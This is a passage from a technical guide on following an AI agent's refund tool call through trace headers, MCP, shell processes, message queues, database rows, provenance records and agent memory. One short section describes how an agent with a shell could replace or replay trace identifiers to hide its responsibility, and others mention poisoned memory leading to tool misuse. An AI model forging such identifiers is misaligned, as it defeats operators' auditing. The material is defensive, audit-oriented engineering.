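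The client may also send the identifier in a place the server doesn't check. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a `traceparent` header on MCP requests over HTTP, and a server that checks only `_meta` would miss that header.

Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry* explains that when a message contains no trace context, the Python kit makes the server's span a child of whatever span is already active there. The trace is still correct if the active span belongs to the incoming web request and the web library has read the HTTP header. If the active span is unrelated, the refund appears under the wrong operation, with no parentless span to reveal the mistake.

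Proxies usually drop the identifier because they aren't configured to keep it. Portkey's MCP gateway can forward a chosen list of headers and drops the rest, so adding `traceparent` to the list fixes this. A proxy doesn't need to do its own tracing. W3C allows it to pass the header on unchanged, in which case the tool server's span attaches directly to the harness's span and the proxy doesn't appear in the trace. MCP proxies also have to handle `_meta`, and support for that is recent. A build record on Coveralls (2026), a site for test-coverage reports, shows that the proxy ToolHive gained code to inject trace context into `_meta` in February 2026.

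If a user routes Claude Code's model requests through a custom address, Claude Code by default stops sending `traceparent` on its MCP requests over HTTP too, and stops passing it to shell commands. A company that adds a gateway to record model traffic could therefore lose the link to its tools without changing the tools. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1` restores the link.

### Work that moves to another thread

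The identifier can also get lost inside a single program. A tracing library keeps the current span in a context that belongs to the running thread or task. If the tool server hands the refund to another thread, or to a task that was already running, the code there uses that thread's or task's context instead of the refund's.

Until March 2026, the Python MCP SDK lost the sender's trace identifiers before the tool ran. Kludex (2026) explained in *Propagate contextvars.Context through anyio streams without modifying SessionMessage* that the request handler ran in the context of the loop that received messages. The fix stores the sender's context with each message and restores it for the handler.

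An intermediate version restored the context while the program created the task but not while the task ran, so it had no effect on the task's work. The final version included a test worth copying. It sets a value, sends a request, resets the value and checks that the handler still gets the original value.

When context isn't passed correctly, a span can end up with no parent or, worse, the wrong one. If a thread still holds the context of the refund for order 4131 when it processes the refund for order 4127, the refund for 4127 appears under the call for 4131, in a trace that looks complete. Recording the order number on both the tool span and the refund service's span makes the mismatch visible.

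### Shell commands and child processes

An agent without a refund tool might run a script instead. The harness can't send the script an identifier in a message header, but a new process inherits environment variables, which are named text values. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, a release-candidate specification, uses these variables to pass the identifier. The parent process copies its own environment, adds a variable such as `TRACEPARENT` to the copy and starts the child process with it. The child reads the value once, at startup. Because each child gets its own copy, commands that run at the same time don't overwrite each other's identifiers.

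When tracing is on, Claude Code does this for commands in the Bash and PowerShell shells, using the identifier of the span that covers the tool's execution. But the variable has no effect unless the command reads it. An ordinary `curl` command, which sends a web request, doesn't turn it into a header. The shell tool's span then has no children and the refund service starts a new trace. The command can include the header explicitly:

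```
curl -H "traceparent: $TRACEPARENT" https://refunds.shop.example/refunds
```

If a script sends two refunds this way, both have the same parent, so a longer script should open a span for each request. The script also needs an address to send those spans to, because Claude Code doesn't pass its telemetry settings to child processes.

Scripts can start agents as well. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for running Claude Code from other programs, passes the caller's trace context to the agent in an environment variable, so the whole run becomes part of the caller's trace. Interactive sessions ignore this variable to avoid picking up a stray value from a build system or container. An interactive run is therefore intentionally disconnected from the trace of the script that started it.

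Environment variables don't suit a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that handles many calls, because the value set at startup would be wrong from the second call on. The MCP specification advises clients not to tie the lifetime of a local server process to a single task or conversation. Such a server needs a new identifier with every message, and the `_meta` field can carry it.

### Clicks by browser and desktop agents

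Some agents work through a screen. The model outputs a click at certain coordinates, the harness moves the mouse and clicks, and the browser sends, for example, a refund request as it would for a member of staff. The harness can record a span for the click, but the browser doesn't normally attach that span's identifier to the request. In the traces, the click's span therefore has no child spans, and the refund looks as if a person issued it.

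If the testers control the browser, they can usually have the automation software add a header to its requests and change the value before each step. Every request the page sends during that step then carries the same value, including background requests it would have sent anyway, so the header on a request doesn't prove that the agent caused it. The header can also break the page, because browsers restrict which headers a page may send to another site. W3C warns that requests with trace headers may fail for this reason, so it is safer to add the header only to requests for the shop's own addresses.

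A desktop program may offer no place to add an identifier. Giving each run its own user account still identifies the run, but matching a particular click to a particular request then requires comparing their times and content.

### Receivers that start a new trace on purpose

A service that accepts requests from the public has good reasons to ignore the trace context it receives. Splunk, which makes monitoring software, advises in its *Application instrumentation recommendations* against accepting these values from clients outside the service's trust boundary, the set of systems its operator trusts. The operator can configure the firewall to drop the headers or the tracing library to ignore them. Datadog, which also makes monitoring software, lets operators set how each service treats incoming trace headers.

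In this case the identifier arrives, but the receiver discards it. This again produces two traces, but the trace breaks at the same boundary for every caller, and repairing the harness won't fix it. If the refund service belongs to the shop, its operators can continue traces from authenticated internal callers and restart them for everyone else. They can also start a new trace with a span link to the caller's span, which records the connection without letting outsiders add spans to internal traces.

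Senders may also remove the trace context. OpenTelemetry suggests that operators consider not sending it to external services, because the identifiers may reveal something about internal systems. IETF's *RESTCONF Trace Context Headers* (2026), a draft for a network-management protocol, similarly warns that the headers make it easier to follow requests and their downstream effects on other systems, and that unauthorized people could obtain this information. An operator that withholds trace context has to record some other identifier at the boundary, or it can't link the request to what happens in the external service.

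### Why a matching identifier doesn't prove origin

A `traceparent` value doesn't prove who sent it. It is unsigned, so anyone who sees it in a log or an environment variable can add it to their own request. For example, an employee could copy the header from step 7 into a request to refund a friend's order, and the refund service would record that request as a child of the agent's tool call.

An agent with a shell can misuse identifiers too. It could read `TRACEPARENT` and replace it with a random value, or keep the one from step 3 and send it in step 7. A missing identifier therefore doesn't rule out the agent either. A script can also resend an old identifier by accident if it saves a whole request, including the header, and repeats it the next day.

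Other fields in the message, including baggage, are also easy to forge. MCP clients normally include their name and version, but the specification warns that these are self-reported and unsuitable for security decisions.

Comparing records catches many false matches. The parent span should exist in the harness's store, the request should have arrived while that tool call was running, and the order and amount should match the arguments of `call_7a`. If the harness sent one request and the refund service received two with the same parent, one of them must have another cause, such as a retry or a copied header. These checks would not stop a careful forger who can see the agent's traffic.

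A stronger arrangement adds the trace headers where the agent can't alter them. If all the agent's traffic has to pass through a gateway, the gateway can remove any trace headers the agent supplied and write its own. The refund service should then accept those headers only from the gateway. It should also record which credentials each request used, since these are separate evidence of origin. If the header points to step 7 but the request used an employee's login, the header alone isn't enough to blame the agent.

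## Following an action through message queues

When one program sends another a web request, it usually waits for the answer, so the receiver's span fits inside the sender's. With a queue, the sender doesn't wait. The refund service closes its span at 14:00, and the worker's span opens 40 minutes later. The worker's span covers 50 messages but can have only one parent.

### The context attached to each message

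OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for messaging spans* has the producer (the program that sends messages) attach trace context, called the creation context, to each message. The consumer, which reads the message, uses this context to refer back to the producer. If possible, the producer should attach the creation context where programs between the two can't change it. Queue software may also trace its own work, but those traces cover only the transport and don't connect the refund service to the worker.

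The conventions define five types of span:

| Span | Covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `create` | Making one message | Needed only if the refund service sends messages in batches |
| `send` | Handing one or more messages to the queue | Refund service, 14:00 |
| `receive` | Fetching messages from the queue | Worker, 14:40 |
| `process` | Acting on messages | Worker approves the orders |
| `settle` | Telling the queue that the work succeeded | Worker, after the approvals |

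If the refund service sends one message at a time, the context of its `send` span is also the creation context. If it sends refunds in batches, a `create` span for each message gives each one its own creation context. Users may be able to turn `create` spans off, in which case every message in the batch carries the context of the same `send` span. If a batch held refunds from five agents, that context wouldn't show which agent each refund came from.

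### Links by default, parents by exception

A `receive` or `process` span should have a span link to the creation context of every message it covers. The conventions use links by default for three reasons:

- Queue systems work in many different ways, and only links give a consistent structure across all of them.
- A span has at most one parent, so a batch requires links.
- The consumer may already be inside another span. Some queue systems deliver messages as web requests, for example, and the consumer's web library then opens a span before the message code runs.

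When the consumer processes a single message, OpenTelemetry allows the `process` span to be a child of the creation context, so one trace runs from step 7 to the approval. OpenTelemetry recommends against this as a default if the consumer is already inside another span. A library that does it anyway should add a link to that other span.

The choice between a parent and a link affects how an investigator searches. With a parent, a search for the agent's trace identifier also finds the approval. With a link, the approval is in the worker's own trace, and the worker's span stores the link to the agent's trace. An investigator can easily follow that link back from the approval, but going forwards from step 7 means searching later spans for links that contain the agent's trace identifier, which not every trace viewer can do. Anything the worker starts carries the worker's trace identifier, so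 a second queue after the worker adds a second link to follow.

### How Kafka and SQS carry the context

The conventions don't specify where in a message the context goes. They leave that to W3C standards for two messaging protocols, AMQP and MQTT, but those standards are still unfinished. For now, each queue system carries the context in its own way.

Apache Kafka, a widely used open-source system, stores messages as records with headers like those of a web request, and tracing libraries usually write `traceparent` in those headers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Kafka* also recommends recording the partition (a numbered section of a topic) and the offset (the record's position in that partition). Topic, partition and offset together identify one record, so if both the sender and the worker save all three, an investigator can match the two spans even without the creation context.

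Amazon's Simple Queue Service (SQS) has two places for trace context, both in the format of Amazon's own tracing product, X-Ray. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the sender can put a header on its request to SQS, which then applies to every message in that request. It can also set an attribute called `AWSTraceHeader` on an individual message, which overrides the header. The same identifiers look different in the two formats (`a1c9e02b7d4f6831` stands for the refund service's `send` span):

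```
traceparent
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-a1c9e02b7d4f6831-01

AWSTraceHeader
Root=1-4bf92f35-77b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736;Parent=a1c9e02b7d4f6831;Sampled=1
```

A text search for the 32-digit trace identifier would miss the X-Ray version because of the extra hyphen.

According to AWS's *Message metadata for Amazon SQS*, `AWSTraceHeader` must use the X-Ray format, so a `traceparent` value has to go into an ordinary message attribute. Sample code from Last9 (2026), a monitoring company, does this. The attribute counts toward a limit of ten, and SQS rejects messages that exceed it. Cosentino's *Camel-AWS2-SQS* reports a fault in Apache Camel, a library for connecting systems, which turned every header into an attribute and so could exceed the limit and make the send fail.

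SQS returns `AWSTraceHeader` only to a consumer that requests it. Functions on AWS Lambda, which runs code on demand, pick up the trace context automatically, but developers of other workers have to write code to retrieve it. The AWS sample code reads the context of the first message it receives and makes it the parent of the worker's current operation. This works for workers that process one message at a time, which is the only case AWS supports for this kind of worker. In a worker that handles batches, the same code would attribute every approval in a batch to the first message.

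### The batch of 50

The worker can record its batch in two ways. One is a single `process` span with all the links:

```
process refunds            links: message 1, message 2, ... message 50
├── UPDATE orders
├── UPDATE orders
└── ...                    (48 more)
```

Here any of the 50 messages could have caused each of the 50 updates, and 50 of the 2,500 possible pairs are correct. Instrumentation should put values that differ between messages, such as message identifiers, on the individual links, but that only helps if the updates carry matching values.

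The other way is one `process` span per message:

```
receive refunds            links: message 1, message 2, ... message 50

process refunds            link: message 1
└── UPDATE orders

process refunds            link: message 2
└── UPDATE orders
...
process refunds            link: message 31  (the refund from call_7a)
└── UPDATE orders
...
```

Now each update has one candidate, and the investigator can follow the link for message 31 to the refund service's `send` span and from there up to `call_7a`.

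A tracing library may not produce the second version by itself. When a worker fetches its own messages, the conventions ask for a `receive` span and leave `process` spans optional. Frameworks such as Spring Boot, which fetch messages and pass them to the developer's code, can add them. In a plain worker the developer has to open the spans in the loop:

```python
for message in messages:
    sender = read_context(message)
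    with tracer.start_as_current_span("process refunds",
                                      links=[Link(sender)]):
        approve(message.order)
```

Without any `process` span, the updates may have no connection to the messages at all, because the `receive` span covers only the fetching.

If the worker approves all 50 orders with a single database statement, there is only one update to record, so separate spans don't help. The worker can instead label each link with its order number. An investigator starting from order 4127 can then follow the link with that number and ignore the other 49.

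Large batches can also exceed limits on the number of links. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* sets a default limit of 128 links per span, so a batch of 50 fits, but a batch of 200 could lose 72 of its links. The library should log a warning when this happens. In X-Ray, a segment (roughly equivalent to a span) can link to at most 20 traces, according to AWS's *Tracing event-driven applications*. If the 50 refunds came from 50 traces, a single segment would lack links to at least 30 of them.

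One span per message means more spans to export. By default, the OpenTelemetry library holds up to 2,048 finished spans awaiting export and drops any new ones beyond that. A worker that processes thousands of messages in a burst may need a higher limit.

### Redelivery, copies and merged messages

A message doesn't always go from one producer to one consumer exactly once. The table applies only if the programs that handle the message follow the conventions.

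| What happens to the message | What leads back to step 7 | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The queue delivers it twice | Creation context, message identifier | Which delivery made the change |
| It goes to a dead-letter queue and returns | Creation context | When the producer first sent it |
| Several consumers read it | Creation context, in each consumer's link | Which consumer made the change |
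| A program splits it into several | A link to that program's `send` or `create` span, then its link to the original | Which part made the change |
| A program merges it with others | A link to that program's `send` span, then its links to all the originals | Which original was responsible |

Queues redeliver a message when the consumer hasn't confirmed it in time. Suppose the worker approves order 4127 and crashes before confirming the message. The queue delivers the message again, and a second `process` span appears with a link to the same `send` span. Both links are correct, because both approvals come from one tool call. If the agent had requested the refund twice, there would be two messages with different creation contexts. SQS also keeps an approximate count of deliveries for each message, but according to AWS's *Message*, it returns the count only if the worker requests it. Saving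 this count on the `process` span makes redeliveries easy to recognise.

A dead-letter queue holds messages that consumers have repeatedly failed to process. Once staff have fixed the fault, they can send the messages back, which AWS calls a redrive. AWS's *Learn how to configure a dead-letter queue redrive in Amazon SQS* warns that each returned message gets a new message identifier and enqueue time (the time it entered the queue), so matching by message identifier fails. SQS can't modify messages during a redrive, so a creation context inside the message should survive. Without that context, a refund from Monday that staff redrive on Thursday looks like a refund from Thursday. For standard queues, AWS's *Setting-up dead-letter queue retention in Amazon SQS* states that the earlier move into the dead-letter queue doesn't change the enqueue time.

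Some teams use their own script to return failed messages, reading each one and sending a new one. If the script copies only the body, the original context is lost, and the tracing library will probably attach the script's context instead. If the script also copies the original context, the library should keep it, because modifying a user-supplied context goes against the OpenTelemetry conventions.

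Several consumers may read the same message, for example if a fraud-monitoring service also subscribes to refunds. The worker and the fraud service then each have a span that links to the refund service's `send` span, and the name of the consumer or consumer group shows which is which. The groups can read at different speeds, and in Kafka a team can start a new consumer weeks later and have it read old records, if Kafka still has them. Any effects the new consumer causes would have correct links to step 7, although their immediate cause is somebody starting that consumer.

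Merging causes the most trouble because it recreates the batch problem inside a single message. If a program combines 50 approvals into one message for the accounting system, that message has one creation context, which leads to a program with 50 links. The usual fix of one span per message doesn't work because there is only one message, so the merging program has to list each original tool-call identifier in it, next to the order it belongs to.

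### Traces that disappear before the effect

A correct link can point to a span that nobody stored. By default, OpenTelemetry's library records every trace it starts and follows the sender's recording flag for traces that began elsewhere, but operators of busy systems often keep only some traces. A discarded span still has an identifier that goes into the message, so no one can tell from the worker's link that its target is missing.

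Sampling keeps both the agent's trace and the worker's less often when they are joined by a link than by a parent relation because, as OpenTelemetry's *Links-based sampling* points out, linked traces are sampled independently. If the shop keeps 10 per cent of traces, it keeps both only about 1 per cent of the time. With a parent relation, the worker would by default follow the sampling flag in the message, so both parts would be kept 10 per cent of the time.

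The same document describes a sampler that keeps a consumer's span if at least one linked span was sampled. This brings the figure back to 10 per cent, but it can't recover an agent trace that the harness has already discarded. It also stores a lot of data, because at a 10 per cent rate, a batch of 50 messages would have a 99.5 per cent chance of containing at least one sampled message and being kept.

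Many operators use tail sampling instead. A collector gathers the spans of each trace, waits, then decides whether to keep the trace, often favouring errors and slow requests. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) gives the default wait as 30 seconds, and Grafana's *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling*, which documents a version of the same component, specifies that the wait starts with the first span of the trace. The collector therefore decides about the agent's trace within roughly half a minute of the refund, some 39 minutes before the worker approves it. If steps 1 to 6 took longer than 30 seconds, the collector may decide before the refund happens. When it decides, the trace probably looks like any other successful run.

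Long agent turns cause a related problem. Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, notes that if a trace takes longer than the collector's waiting period, the collector decides whether to keep the trace with some spans missing. The `invoke_agent` span ends last, so a rule that checks for an attribute on that span may run before the span arrives.

If the worker's span is a child of the creation context, it joins the agent's trace 40 minutes late. The sampler keeps a limited number of traces in memory, 50,000 by default, and a late span gets the earlier sampling decision only if its trace is still there. In a shop that starts 100 traces a second, a trace stays in memory for a little over eight minutes. After that, the sampler treats the worker's span as part of a new trace and makes a new decision, which may differ from the first. OpenTelemetry offers a decision cache, off by default,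 that stores trace identifiers for longer. The cache doesn't help if the worker's span is connected by a link instead, because the worker's trace then has a different identifier.

Raising the wait to 40 minutes isn't a good solution. At 100 traces a second, the collector would have to hold 240,000 traces, and the payment on Tuesday would still come too late. Elastic has added a way to hold traces on disk. In a trial with a five-minute wait, this option, together with earlier decisions, cut memory use by up to 65 per cent but roughly doubled processor use.

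For a test it is simpler to keep everything. The first setting goes on every service along the path, including the worker and the nightly job:

```
OTEL_TRACES_SAMPLER=always_on
```

Elastic suggests this value for temporary use in testing. A service with this setting records its spans even if the sender's flag is 0. In a separate test environment, the collector can then run without tail sampling, or with a single `always_sample` rule. If the test shares a collector with production traffic, the shop can mark test runs with an attribute of its own and add a rule for it:

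```yaml
processors:
  tail_sampling:
    decision_wait: 30s
    num_traces: 50000
    decision_cache:
      sampled_cache_size: 500000
    policies:
      - name: keep-agent-tests
        type: boolean_attribute
        boolean_attribute: { key: shop.agent_test, value: true }
      # the shop's usual rules follow
```

At least one span in each trace must have the attribute and reach the collector before the collector decides whether to keep the trace. For the worker's trace, the refund service puts the value in the message and the worker copies it to its `process` span. If a worker puts test and production messages in one batch, the collector will keep the whole batch's trace, which is harmless. The shop should also check its existing `drop` rules, because a match on one of them overrides the new rule. After the test, the collector's `sampling_trace_dropped_too_early` metric shows whether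 it ran out of room and discarded traces before deciding.

Even when sampling keeps a trace, the trace store commonly deletes it after days or weeks. SQS can hold a message for up to 14 days, and a redrive restarts that period, so a message can outlast the trace of the step that sent it. Testers can avoid losing the agent's traces by exporting them when a run ends and saving them with the results.

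It also helps to put the tool-call identifier, `call_7a`, in the message and have the worker save it on the `process` span for order 4127. If the agent's trace has been deleted, the trace identifier in the worker's link may still identify the run, but finding step 7 in the harness's log requires the tool-call identifier.

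## Following an action through stored data and scheduled jobs

At 14:40 the worker changes the row for order 4127 to "approved". At 23:00 a timer starts the nightly job, which reads the row and sends a payment request. The two programs exchange no messages, so nothing carries the worker's trace context to the job, and the job's trace begins with the timer. Debezium's *Distributed Tracing*, the documentation of a tool that reads changes out of databases, describes the active trace as ending at the database write.

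To connect the two traces, the shop has to store linking information when the worker writes the row and retrieve it when the job reads the row. The simplest of several ways to do this is to add a column.

### An identifier beside the row

The worker has `call_7a` from the message, so it can write that value into the row along with the new status. The nightly job opens one span per order and copies the value onto that span. If the worker also saves its `traceparent`, the job can add a span link to the worker's span. As with messages, the tool-call identifier is more durable than the `traceparent`.

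Suppose the job finds these rows at 23:00:

| Order | Status | Pay to | Last changed | `tool_call_id` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4098 | approved | card 07 | 14:40 | `call_3c` |
| 4127 | approved | card 42 | 17:20 | `call_2f` |
| 4130 | approved | card 19 | 16:05 | (empty) |

Order 4098 is straightforward. The empty value for order 4130 could mean that a staff member approved the refund or that some program doesn't fill in the column. If staff tools write their own identifier, an empty value always indicates a fault.

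Order 4127 has an unexpected identifier, `call_2f` instead of `call_7a`. At 17:20 the customer started a second chat and asked for the money to go to a different card, and a step in that run updated the row. The identifier column holds only one value, so the new identifier replaced the old one. An investigator would trace the payment to `call_2f`, which only changed where the money went. A program could also cause the opposite mistake by updating the row but not the column, which would leave the old identifier in place and make the change appear to come from `call_7a`.

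### The outbox pattern

The shop could also send the payment program a message to act on, so that trace context can again travel in a message. The worker would then have to both change the row and send the message, and a crash between the two steps would leave only one of them done.

Richardson (2025), in *Pattern: Transactional outbox*, describes the usual solution. The worker changes the row and writes the message to an outbox table in the same database in a single transaction, so the database applies both changes or neither. A separate program, the relay, later sends the messages.

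```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'approved' WHERE id = 4127;
INSERT INTO outbox (order_id, event, tool_call_id, traceparent)
VALUES (4127, 'refund approved', 'call_7a',
        '00-c81e5b02f7a94d3e86b1d0457e92af63-3d70f2b8a6c1945e-01');
COMMIT;
```

The `traceparent` here belongs to the worker's span. Each change gets its own outbox row, so the change at 17:20 doesn't overwrite anything.

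Debezium can serve as the relay, reading the database's change log and sending the outbox rows to Kafka. The application saves its span context in a column named `tracingspancontext`, and Debezium continues that trace with two spans. One starts when the database logged the change and the other when Debezium processed it, so the gap between their start times is how long the change waited. Without a saved context, Debezium starts a new span unconnected to the application's trace. This version of the documentation uses the older OpenTracing. Debezium's *Create OTEL end-to-end example*, an issue tracker entry, outlines the same path for OpenTelemetry, with a single trace from the first application through the database and Kafka to a second application.

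Richardson warns that a developer may forget to write the outbox message. If payments depend on the outbox, somebody will notice when a customer doesn't get paid, but if the shop uses the outbox only for tracing, the omission may go unnoticed until an investigation. Richardson also warns that the relay may send a message twice if it crashes after sending it but before recording that it did. Two payments that trace back to one outbox row therefore suggest a fault in the relay or the payment program, rather than a second decision by the agent.

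morling.dev's *Revisiting the Outbox Pattern* explains that the relay works asynchronously, so other systems lag behind the database. Testers can use the unsent rows in the outbox as a list of pending effects and keep a test's observation window open until the relay has sent them.

### A history of each row

A version history keeps every state of the row together with its writer:

| Version of order 4127 | Written | Status | Pay to | Written by |
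|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On delivery | delivered | card 11 | delivery service |
| 2 | Monday 14:40 | approved | card 11 | `call_7a` |
| 3 | Monday 17:20 | approved | card 42 | `call_2f` |

If the nightly job records that it read version 3, an investigator can compare each version with the one before and find that the approval came from `call_7a` and the card from `call_2f`. Both calls contributed to the payment. Without version 2 there would have been no payment, and without version 3 the money would have gone to card 11. An attribution should therefore specify whether it explains why the payment happened or where the money went.

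The job should save the version number of the row it reads instead of relying on times. If somebody changes the row at two seconds past 23:00, the time alone won't show whether the job read it before or after the change.

A database trigger, code that the database runs on every change, can write the history even when a program's developers forgot to. The trigger needs the identifier, which the worker can supply as a variable. That variable should last for only one transaction, because programs often share a pool of database connections. If the variable stayed on a connection, the trigger would record the next program's changes under `call_7a`.

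A history also records deletions, which an extra column can't. Suppose the nightly job skips any order with an entry in a table of fraud holds, and an agent deletes the hold on order 4127. The job then pays the order because the hold is gone, and the identifier stored in that row was deleted with it.

### Workflow engines

A workflow engine, such as Temporal, runs a long process as a single program. It saves the program's progress, so the program can wait for hours or days and then resume on another machine. The whole refund could be one workflow that approves the order, waits until 23:00, sends the payment request, waits for the webhook and emails the buyer. The shop would pass in `call_7a` at the start, and the engine would keep it in the saved state until Tuesday.

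This option takes the most work because the shop has to rewrite the worker and the nightly job. It covers only programs that run inside the engine, so if the accounting system reads the orders table on its own, the trace again won't connect the write to the read. A workflow should end its span before a wait and open a new one afterwards, linked to the old one, because a crash can destroy a span that is still open.

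### The refund in W3C PROV

The version history is already a simple form of provenance. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a general vocabulary for such records, with three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a message or one version of a row.
- An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities. Approving an order is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

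The two main relations are `used`, from an activity to an entity it consumed, and `wasGeneratedBy`, from an entity to the activity that produced it. Here is the refund's path, in a simplified notation:

```
call_7a          wasAssociatedWith   refund_helper
accept_refund    wasInformedBy       call_7a
message_31       wasGeneratedBy      accept_refund

approve_4127     used                message_31
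approve_4127     used                order_4127_v1
order_4127_v2    wasGeneratedBy      approve_4127

change_card      wasInformedBy       call_2f
change_card      used                order_4127_v2
order_4127_v3    wasGeneratedBy      change_card

nightly_job      used                order_4127_v3
payment_4127     wasGeneratedBy      nightly_job
payment_4127     wasDerivedFrom      order_4127_v3
```

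`wasAssociatedWith` assigns responsibility for an activity. `wasInformedBy` means that one activity used something another generated, without specifying what, so it suits the web request from the refund tool to the refund service.

From the bottom up, the payment leads back to version 3, then to version 2, then to message 31 and `call_7a`. A trace alone can't represent this path because it contains only operations. In PROV, data items are nodes in the graph, so version 3 of the row connects two programs that never communicated. An activity can also have any number of inputs.

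Each version of the row has to be a separate entity. In W3C's example, a car in Boston may be one entity and the same car in Cambridge another, with the drive between them using the first and generating the second. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) explains that if a program reads and writes the same file, and each has only one node in the graph, they form a loop in which each depends on the other. Without separate versions, the worker would create the same kind of loop with order 4127.

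The last line of the example, `wasDerivedFrom`, is a stronger claim than the others. Suppose the nightly job reads 180 rows and sends 180 payment requests. If the record contains only `used` and `wasGeneratedBy`, every request could depend on every row. W3C states that a chain of use and generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, and gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. PROV doesn't specify how to establish that one entity affected another. This is easy for the nightly job, because its developer knows that each request is built from one row, but much harder for a language model.

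### Provenance relations for AI agents

Researchers have extended PROV to cover such models. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) does so for workflows that AI agents steer, on the grounds that earlier PROV extensions for software agents lack the concepts these workflows need. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, goes further and defines nine relations in four families, which differ in the evidence they require:

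| Family | Relations | Example from the refund | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use, Generate, Update | The agent's prompt in step 7 included the return policy | Usually from the harness's log |
| Content derivation | Derive | The agent's summary in step 3 came from the policy text | Check whether one text is a transformation of the other |
| Causal | Trigger, Depend-on | The summary led the agent to call the refund tool (Trigger); the customer's message supplied the order number (Depend-on) | Remove or change the suspected cause and rerun |
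| Semantic support | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | The policy contradicts the summary | Compare the contents |

Trigger concerns whether a step happened, and Depend-on concerns how it behaved. A log can establish Trigger only when the harness starts a step in response to an event. The order of events is not enough to establish either relation, and the survey deliberately leaves "came before" out of its relations.

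If B derives from A and C derives from B, then C derives from A, but triggering is not transitive in this way. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels an approved refund. The cancellation triggers an alert, and the alert triggers a member of staff to restore the refund. The customer would have received the money even if the agent had not cancelled the refund. An investigator who has confirmed every causal link in a chain therefore still has to test whether the last effect depends on the first step.

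The survey also classifies links by origin. A harness can record a link as it happens, a person or model can infer it afterwards, or the agent can declare it, for example by giving a reason for its action. Declared links are the weakest, since a model may cite a document that it didn't use. In this scheme, any claim that a step is responsible for an outcome is inferred. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for AI agents, records explicit links from a model call through tool calls to resources and audit records. It also identifies any required records that are missing, but makes no claim about causation in the survey's sense.

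The survey found three gaps in the literature:

- Few systems combine fine-grained provenance with more than one use, such as debugging, audit or recovery.
- None of the 25 entries in its catalogue of benchmarks tests the complete chain from evidence and tool outputs through memory to changes in outside systems.
- Descriptions of these systems rarely report any protection against later edits, such as hash chains.

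The reviewers started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, and no second person coded the works independently, so relevant systems may be missing. The second gap matters most for the refund, because no benchmark in the catalogue measures how often a method correctly links a payment on Tuesday to a step on Monday.

### Files, configuration and code

A row has room for another column, but other kinds of stored data need a different place for the identifier.

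For a file, the harness can log the path, a hash of the contents and the tool call that wrote it. The hash still identifies an exact copy under a new name or on another machine, but any edit to the contents breaks the match. Labels in the file's metadata survive some edits but are often lost in copying.

The harness's record may not show which files a script wrote. *AgentSight* (2025) collects evidence from the operating system instead. It uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, to capture the agent's prompts and responses along with the system calls and process events on the same machine. These records can show which process wrote a file. Nobody has rerun the agent without the prompt, so by the survey's definitions the combined records are not definitive evidence of causation, although the paper presents them as such.

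Configuration changes spread effects more widely. Suppose an agent raises the return deadline in the shop's settings from 30 to 90 days. For weeks afterwards, other programs approve refunds that they would otherwise have refused, and none of their traces contains the agent. If each service records its settings version on its spans, an investigator can find every refund decided under the new deadline. Only some of these refunds were caused by the change. A return after 12 days would have been approved anyway, so the investigator has to check each refund against the old deadline, which is easy because the rule is simple.

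Most teams keep code in a version-control system such as Git, which stores each set of changes as a commit with a message. The harness can put the run and tool-call identifiers in that message, and the running service can record the commit it was built from on its spans. The link can break when a developer combines several commits into one and discards their messages. Reformatting the code causes the same problem as the second change to order 4127, because the formatter becomes the last writer of lines that the agent wrote.

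Each of these records covers one kind of stored data. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) combines them in a single graph, built for OpenClaw from code, configuration, file-access logs, model and tool logs, and stored data. It then uses rules to search the graph for risky paths, including one in which false content enters the agent's memory in one session and leads to tool misuse in another.

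### Notes in the agent's memory

Many agents save notes for later runs. Suppose an agent refunds order 4127 on Monday, then writes in its memory that late returns are acceptable for regular customers. On Thursday, another run loads the note and refunds order 4302 because of it. Thursday's trace is complete, but it links the refund only to a tool call made that day, not to Monday's run, unless the harness recorded where the note came from.

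Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a tool for such cases called NeuroTaint. In one of their examples, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on day 1. On day 4 a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the note and puts the figure in the report. A tracker that works within one session sees only a legitimate retrieval followed by a report. NeuroTaint works in stages:

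1. When the agent saves the note, the tool stores labels with it that identify the original source.
2. When a later session retrieves the note, the tool restores the labels. It doesn't yet conclude that the note had any effect.
3. When the agent makes a sensitive tool call, the tool checks whether the note's content appears in the arguments, either word for word or paraphrased.
4. If it doesn't, the tool asks a model whether the agent would still have made the call with neutral text in place of the note.

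The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from source to tool call. Precision was 0.921 and recall was 0.935, which means it found about 187 of the 200 real flows and raised about 16 false alarms. Its combined score on the two measures was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for an earlier tracker. The researchers wrote the scenarios with these kinds of flow in mind, so results on ordinary agent runs could be worse. The final check is also a model's prediction of what the agent would have done, which is weaker evidence than rerunning the agent.

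*From Agent Traces to Trust* concludes that the memory systems it reviewed leave most of this work to outside tools, and that the resulting lineage doesn't last beyond the session. The claim about sessions seems too strong for NeuroTaint, which the survey includes, because Cai and colleagues save the labels to disk between sessions.

An operator can do the simple part without such a tool. The harness should store the run, step and tool call with every note, and record which notes it put into each prompt. Memory systems merge and rewrite notes, so the harness should also keep old versions and give each merged note the identifiers of everything that went into it. With these records, an investigator can trace a note back to its source and forward to the runs that loaded it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, covers both where a stored fact came from and which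 other state descends from it. If Monday's note turns out to be wrong, the operator has to delete it and also find the runs that loaded it and any notes those runs wrote as a result.

### Dependency explosion

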